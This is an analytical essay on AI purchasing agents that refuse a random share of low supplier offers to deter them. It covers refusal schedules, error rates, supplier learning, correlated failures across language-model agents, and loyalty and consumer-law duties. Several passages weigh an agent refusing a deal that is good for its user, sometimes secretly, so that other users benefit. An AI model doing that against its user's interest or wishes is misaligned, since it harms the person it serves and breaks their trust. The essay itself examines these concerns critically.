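An agent that follows the formula refuses (1 − *s*)/6 of its deals. The same refusal schedule therefore produces a refusal rate of 13 percent when *s* is 0.2, 10 percent when it is 0.4 and under 2 percent when it is 0.9. Once the principal has chosen the schedule, the suppliers determine the refusal rate.

A manager who orders the agent to refuse 10 percent of deals can therefore do harm. If 90 percent of suppliers are responsive, the agent can reach the target only by refusing every offer of 4, which lowers its average from 4.83 to 4.50. If it instead refuses only 10 percent of the offers of 4, a supplier who offers 4 averages 5.4. Responsive suppliers will then offer 4 too, and the agent will average 3.6, less than it would get by accepting every offer.

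The refusal rate is also a poor measure of performance. In the model, an agent that accepts only offers of 4 or more and an agent that accepts every offer both refuse nothing, but the first can earn ten times as much. A falling refusal rate may mean that suppliers have learned to make better offers or that the agent has started accepting worse ones, so the principal needs to track the offers as well.

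Professional car dealers already miss a fifth or more of deals, so a principal would also hardly notice an agent deliberately refusing 2 percent unless the agent records why it refused each offer.

### Margins and mistakes

Under the formula, a supplier earns almost as much from a low offer as from a fair one, so the principal may want a larger margin. Suppose the agent accepts offers of 4 with probability 5/6 − *m*, where *m* is the margin. Each such offer then loses the supplier a further 6*m* on average, and the agent a further 4*m*. With a margin of 0.05, the supplier loses a further 0.3 and the agent 0.2.

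The margin lowers the agent's payoff only when a supplier offers 4. If 90 percent of suppliers are responsive, a margin of 0.05 lowers the average payoff by just 0.02 per deal. It raises the share of responsive suppliers needed to break even from 40 to 46 percent, but the agent recovers the loss if the margin leads about one in nine of the suppliers who would otherwise offer 4 to offer 5.

The agent will also misread some offers. Suppose it mistakes one fair offer in ten for an offer of 4, and one offer of 4 in ten for a fair one. Fair suppliers now lose some deals, and greedy ones sometimes get away with it, so the agent has to be stricter. If *e* is the error rate in both directions, it can accept apparently low offers with a probability of less than

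$$\frac{5-11e}{6-11e}$$

With an error rate of 10 percent, this means refusing just over 20 percent of the offers that look low, up from 17 percent. Once the error rate passes 45 percent, even refusing every offer that looks low won't make low offers unprofitable.

Misreading offers matters most when nearly all suppliers are fair. If 90 percent of suppliers offer 5 and the agent misreads one offer in ten, half of the suppliers it refuses will have made fair offers. But the agent refuses fewer than four deals in a hundred, so a company could have a person check each refusal before the agent sends it.

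### What suppliers can observe

The responsive suppliers in the model know the schedule exactly. When they have to learn it from past deals, the agent needs larger margins, as Muthukumar and Sahai's work implies. The table assumes that one responsive supplier in ten still misjudges the record and offers 4.

| What suppliers know | Offers of 4 refused | Responsive share needed to beat accepting 4 |
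|---|---|---|
| The exact schedule | 17% | 40% |
| 200 earlier offers of 4 | 21% | 51% |
| 20 earlier offers of 4 | 30% | 61% |
| That the agent always refuses 4 | 100% | 80% |

The random schedule is much less attractive when suppliers have only a short record to learn from. Even these figures are optimistic, because Muthukumar and Sahai assume that observers already believe the other player follows one fixed strategy and only have to estimate it. A real supplier may doubt that there is a fixed strategy.

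A flat rule is easier to learn than a random schedule. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) proves that, in a natural class of games, a patient player's reputation for one action works no matter how little its opponents remember. Earlier results for noisy evidence required opponents to have unlimited memories. If suppliers understood a flat refusal immediately, it would do better than a random schedule with a record of 20 offers when at least about 93 percent of suppliers were responsive.

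Suppliers must also be able to tell a deliberate refusal from an ordinary one. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) studies players whose observers can distinguish some of their actions but not others. Its experiment with random games suggests that a player gets most of the value of commitment once observers can sort its actions into just two groups. For a purchasing agent, the two groups could be "we refused because the price was too high" and everything else, so a short explanation with each refusal might be enough.

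### Alternatives and stakes

The deals so far have all been alike, but in practice the agent's alternatives change from week to week, which changes how much the principal loses when the agent refuses. Suppose another supplier would give the principal a gain of 3 on the same part. An offer of 4 is then worth only 1 more than the alternative, and the surplus falls from 10 to 7. The break-even share drops from 40 percent to about 14 percent. If the agent still regards an even split of the surplus as fair, it should now refuse about 42 percent of these offers.

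A principal should first make sure that its agent has an alternative to the deal it would refuse. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated 50 shipping agents, running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that booked freight with 20 carriers for 30 days. On the first day, up to 76 percent of the requests went to the same carrier, which couldn't carry them all. An agent could name three carriers for each load, and if all three were full, the load stayed where it was.

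Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect on this crowding. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' surplus. A purchasing agent should similarly check that its second choice has room before it refuses the first, because other buyers' agents may have the same second choice.

The break-even share doesn't depend on the size of the deal, but a principal can absorb the loss of a small deal more easily than a large one. A company can easily lose one in six orders of printer paper, but a one-in-six chance of losing the only part that keeps its factory open could put it out of business. It might therefore exempt such orders and always accept 4 or more. In the model, an exemption lowers the principal's expected payoff by 0.17 per deal when half the suppliers are responsive and by 0.83 when 90 percent are.

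Even for an exempt order, the agent needs a minimum it will accept, or responsive suppliers will offer almost nothing. If the company can't walk away, no refusal schedule will protect it, so it should sign a contract before the need becomes urgent.

Keeping the exemption secret may be difficult. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones for consumers with different budgets. In one condition, the shopping model received a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. A second model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the consumer would pay. Over a range from $50 to $500, its estimates rose by an average of $1.00 for each extra dollar the consumer was meant to be willing to pay.

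When the shopping agent instead received a confidential budget and no description, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. Removing revealing phrases from the conversations in the first condition hardly helped. The estimates still rose by 93 cents, because the agent gave the consumer away by how it shopped. An agent that knows its company is desperate may likewise reveal this by how it negotiates, so it seems safer not to tell the agent and to have separate code apply the exemption.

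### Measuring how many suppliers respond

A principal who doesn't know *s* can estimate it with an experiment. The agent randomly divides its suppliers into two groups, accepts 4 or more from the first and applies the formula to the second. Once the suppliers have had time to learn, it compares the two groups' average offers. In the model, everyone in the first group offers 4 and the responsive suppliers in the second offer 5, so the difference between the averages is *s*. If some suppliers offer 5 in both groups, the principal should divide the difference by the share of the first group that offers 4.

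The agent has to assign suppliers, rather than individual offers, to the groups. If it randomized each offer separately, every supplier would face an average refusal rate of one in twelve. Offering 4 would then earn a supplier 5.5, and the experiment would deter nobody. If suppliers talk to each other or use the same software, the agent may need to assign whole regions or product categories to the groups.

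The groups also have to be fairly large. If offers within each group have a standard deviation of 1, the principal needs about 800 suppliers per group to estimate *s* to within 0.1 with 95 percent confidence. A small company probably can't run this test, but the vendor of its software could.

The principal can learn little from offers made straight after the change, because suppliers haven't yet seen enough refusals to adjust to it. Telling the second group about its schedule would speed up the adjustment, but the result would then apply only to suppliers that have been told.

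Suppliers may also try to spoil the experiment. Computer scientists have studied this problem in games where a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds to it. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for several ways the leader might learn, the follower can always work out which false preferences to act on to get a nearly optimal result. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) finds that a follower who doesn't know the leader's payoffs at the start can learn to manipulate the leader by trying false responses and watching what the leader does.

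A responsive supplier in the model would pretend to be fixed. Under the bare formula, it loses almost nothing by pretending, and it gains 1 on every later deal if the principal is persuaded to accept 4. With a margin of 0.05, it loses 0.3 per deal while pretending. Even after ten such deals, it would recover its losses within three more once the principal accepts 4.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) has the leader announce in advance how it will treat each type of follower, allowing for followers that imitate another type. A purchasing agent with thousands of suppliers can defend itself more simply by using one schedule for all of them. A single supplier then has little influence over the estimate behind the schedule and little reason to distort it. If the agent instead tailors its schedule to each supplier's past offers, every responsive supplier has a reason to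 look inflexible.

### Refusals that go wrong together

In a large company, losses from random refusals should average out. They may not if the agents' decisions are correlated. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the following formula for the variance of an average of *N* decisions, each with variance σ², when the average correlation between them is ρ:

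$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2$$

The first part shrinks as *N* grows, but the second doesn't. Suppose 100 factories each receive an offer of 4 and refuse with probability 1/6. If they decide independently, the share that refuses has a standard deviation of under 4 percentage points. If their decisions have a correlation of only 0.1, it is about 12 points. The average refusal rate is the same in both cases, but with correlated decisions, far more factories go without parts on the worst days.

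Ross and colleagues had seven language models respond to 64 trading scenarios. After setting aside the trades that each model's reaction to mispricing could explain, they found that the rest were correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Averaging over an unlimited number of models would still have left about half of a single model's variance. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, so buying from several vendors may not help much.

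The agents can avoid one source of correlation by using ordinary code to draw a separate random number for each offer, instead of asking a language model to refuse "sometimes". Shared errors of judgement are harder to fix. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), agents built on the same model can all fail on the same input, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

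In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, language-model traders made prices more accurate when their information was accurate. When every trader read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high, pricing errors reached five to seven times the baseline. A false report that suppliers' costs had fallen could make many purchasing agents mistake fair offers for greedy ones and refuse them. A daily cap on refusals would limit the damage, but suppliers who knew about the cap could save their worst offers until the agent had reached it.

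Correlated errors can also shut out one supplier. If every buyer's agent misreads that supplier's offers as unfair and refuses all unfair offers, the supplier loses all its customers, whereas agents refusing on a random schedule would still accept most of the offers. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of this kind of exclusion, but it deals mainly with hiring.

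### Who loses the deal?

When one company makes all the purchases, it bears the losses and gets the benefits of refusing deals, though it should probably compensate the department whose order it refused. But a consumer agent may refuse a deal worth $40 to one user so that sellers make better offers to thousands of others. That user gets no benefit if they never buy from those sellers again.

In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) argue that the companies behind consumer agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, especially in areas such as finance and health care. They compare this to the duty of a lawyer, who breaches it by using one client's information to benefit another, even if the first client isn't harmed. Giving up one user's deal to help other users looks worse by that standard, because it harms that user.

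Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* finds no settled answer in existing law on whether companies already have such a duty, and notes that companies generally don't accept one in their standard consumer terms. It is also unclear who would owe the duty. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, developers, tool providers and users all shape what an agent does. For example, a vendor might set the refusal schedule while a shopping site runs the agent, and the user might not know about either.

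The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would settle part of this for consumers on large online platforms. Its June discussion draft forbids agents from causing "reasonably foreseeable harm to the user" or going against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Users could not waive these duties by any form of consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on July 21 and that it is pending in committee. It adds that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

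Refusing a good deal so that other people benefit seems hard to reconcile with these duties. A provider might argue that missing a gain isn't harm, or that a user who chose the policy had directed the agent to follow it. The second argument would be much stronger if the user had actually chosen the policy than if the provider had only included it in its terms of service.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority already applies consumer law to AI agents. Its *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", and says that an agent's steering or misleading consumers in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful. Ashurst's *Free agent?* puts the maximum fine at 10 percent of a company's global turnover. A provider that secretly refused deals on users' behalf would be taking a considerable risk.

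Disclosure alone is a weak safeguard. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that users may never see the options an agent turned down. The participants in Anthropic's market didn't notice that a weaker model had got them worse terms, and a refused deal is even easier to miss. Anthropic also said it doesn't think companies should let agents trade without any approval, as it did in the experiment. If an agent asks before each refusal, though, a user who stands to lose $40 will usually tell it to accept. The agent should therefore ask for consent to refuse deals before any offers arrive, and let users exclude purchases such as medicine or urgent repairs.

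The provider could also compensate users whose deals the agent refuses. In the model with half the suppliers responsive, the agent refuses one deal in twelve, and each refusal costs a user 4. If the provider charges users who receive fair offers 0.67 each, it collects just enough to repay these losses. Users with fair offers keep 4.33, and everyone else gets at least 4, which is what they would have got if the agent had accepted every offer of 4.

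This works without subsidy whenever at least 40 percent of suppliers are responsive. It also preserves deterrence, because the supplier still loses its 6 when the agent refuses. The main difficulty is estimating what a lost deal was worth to the user, who has an incentive to exaggerate.
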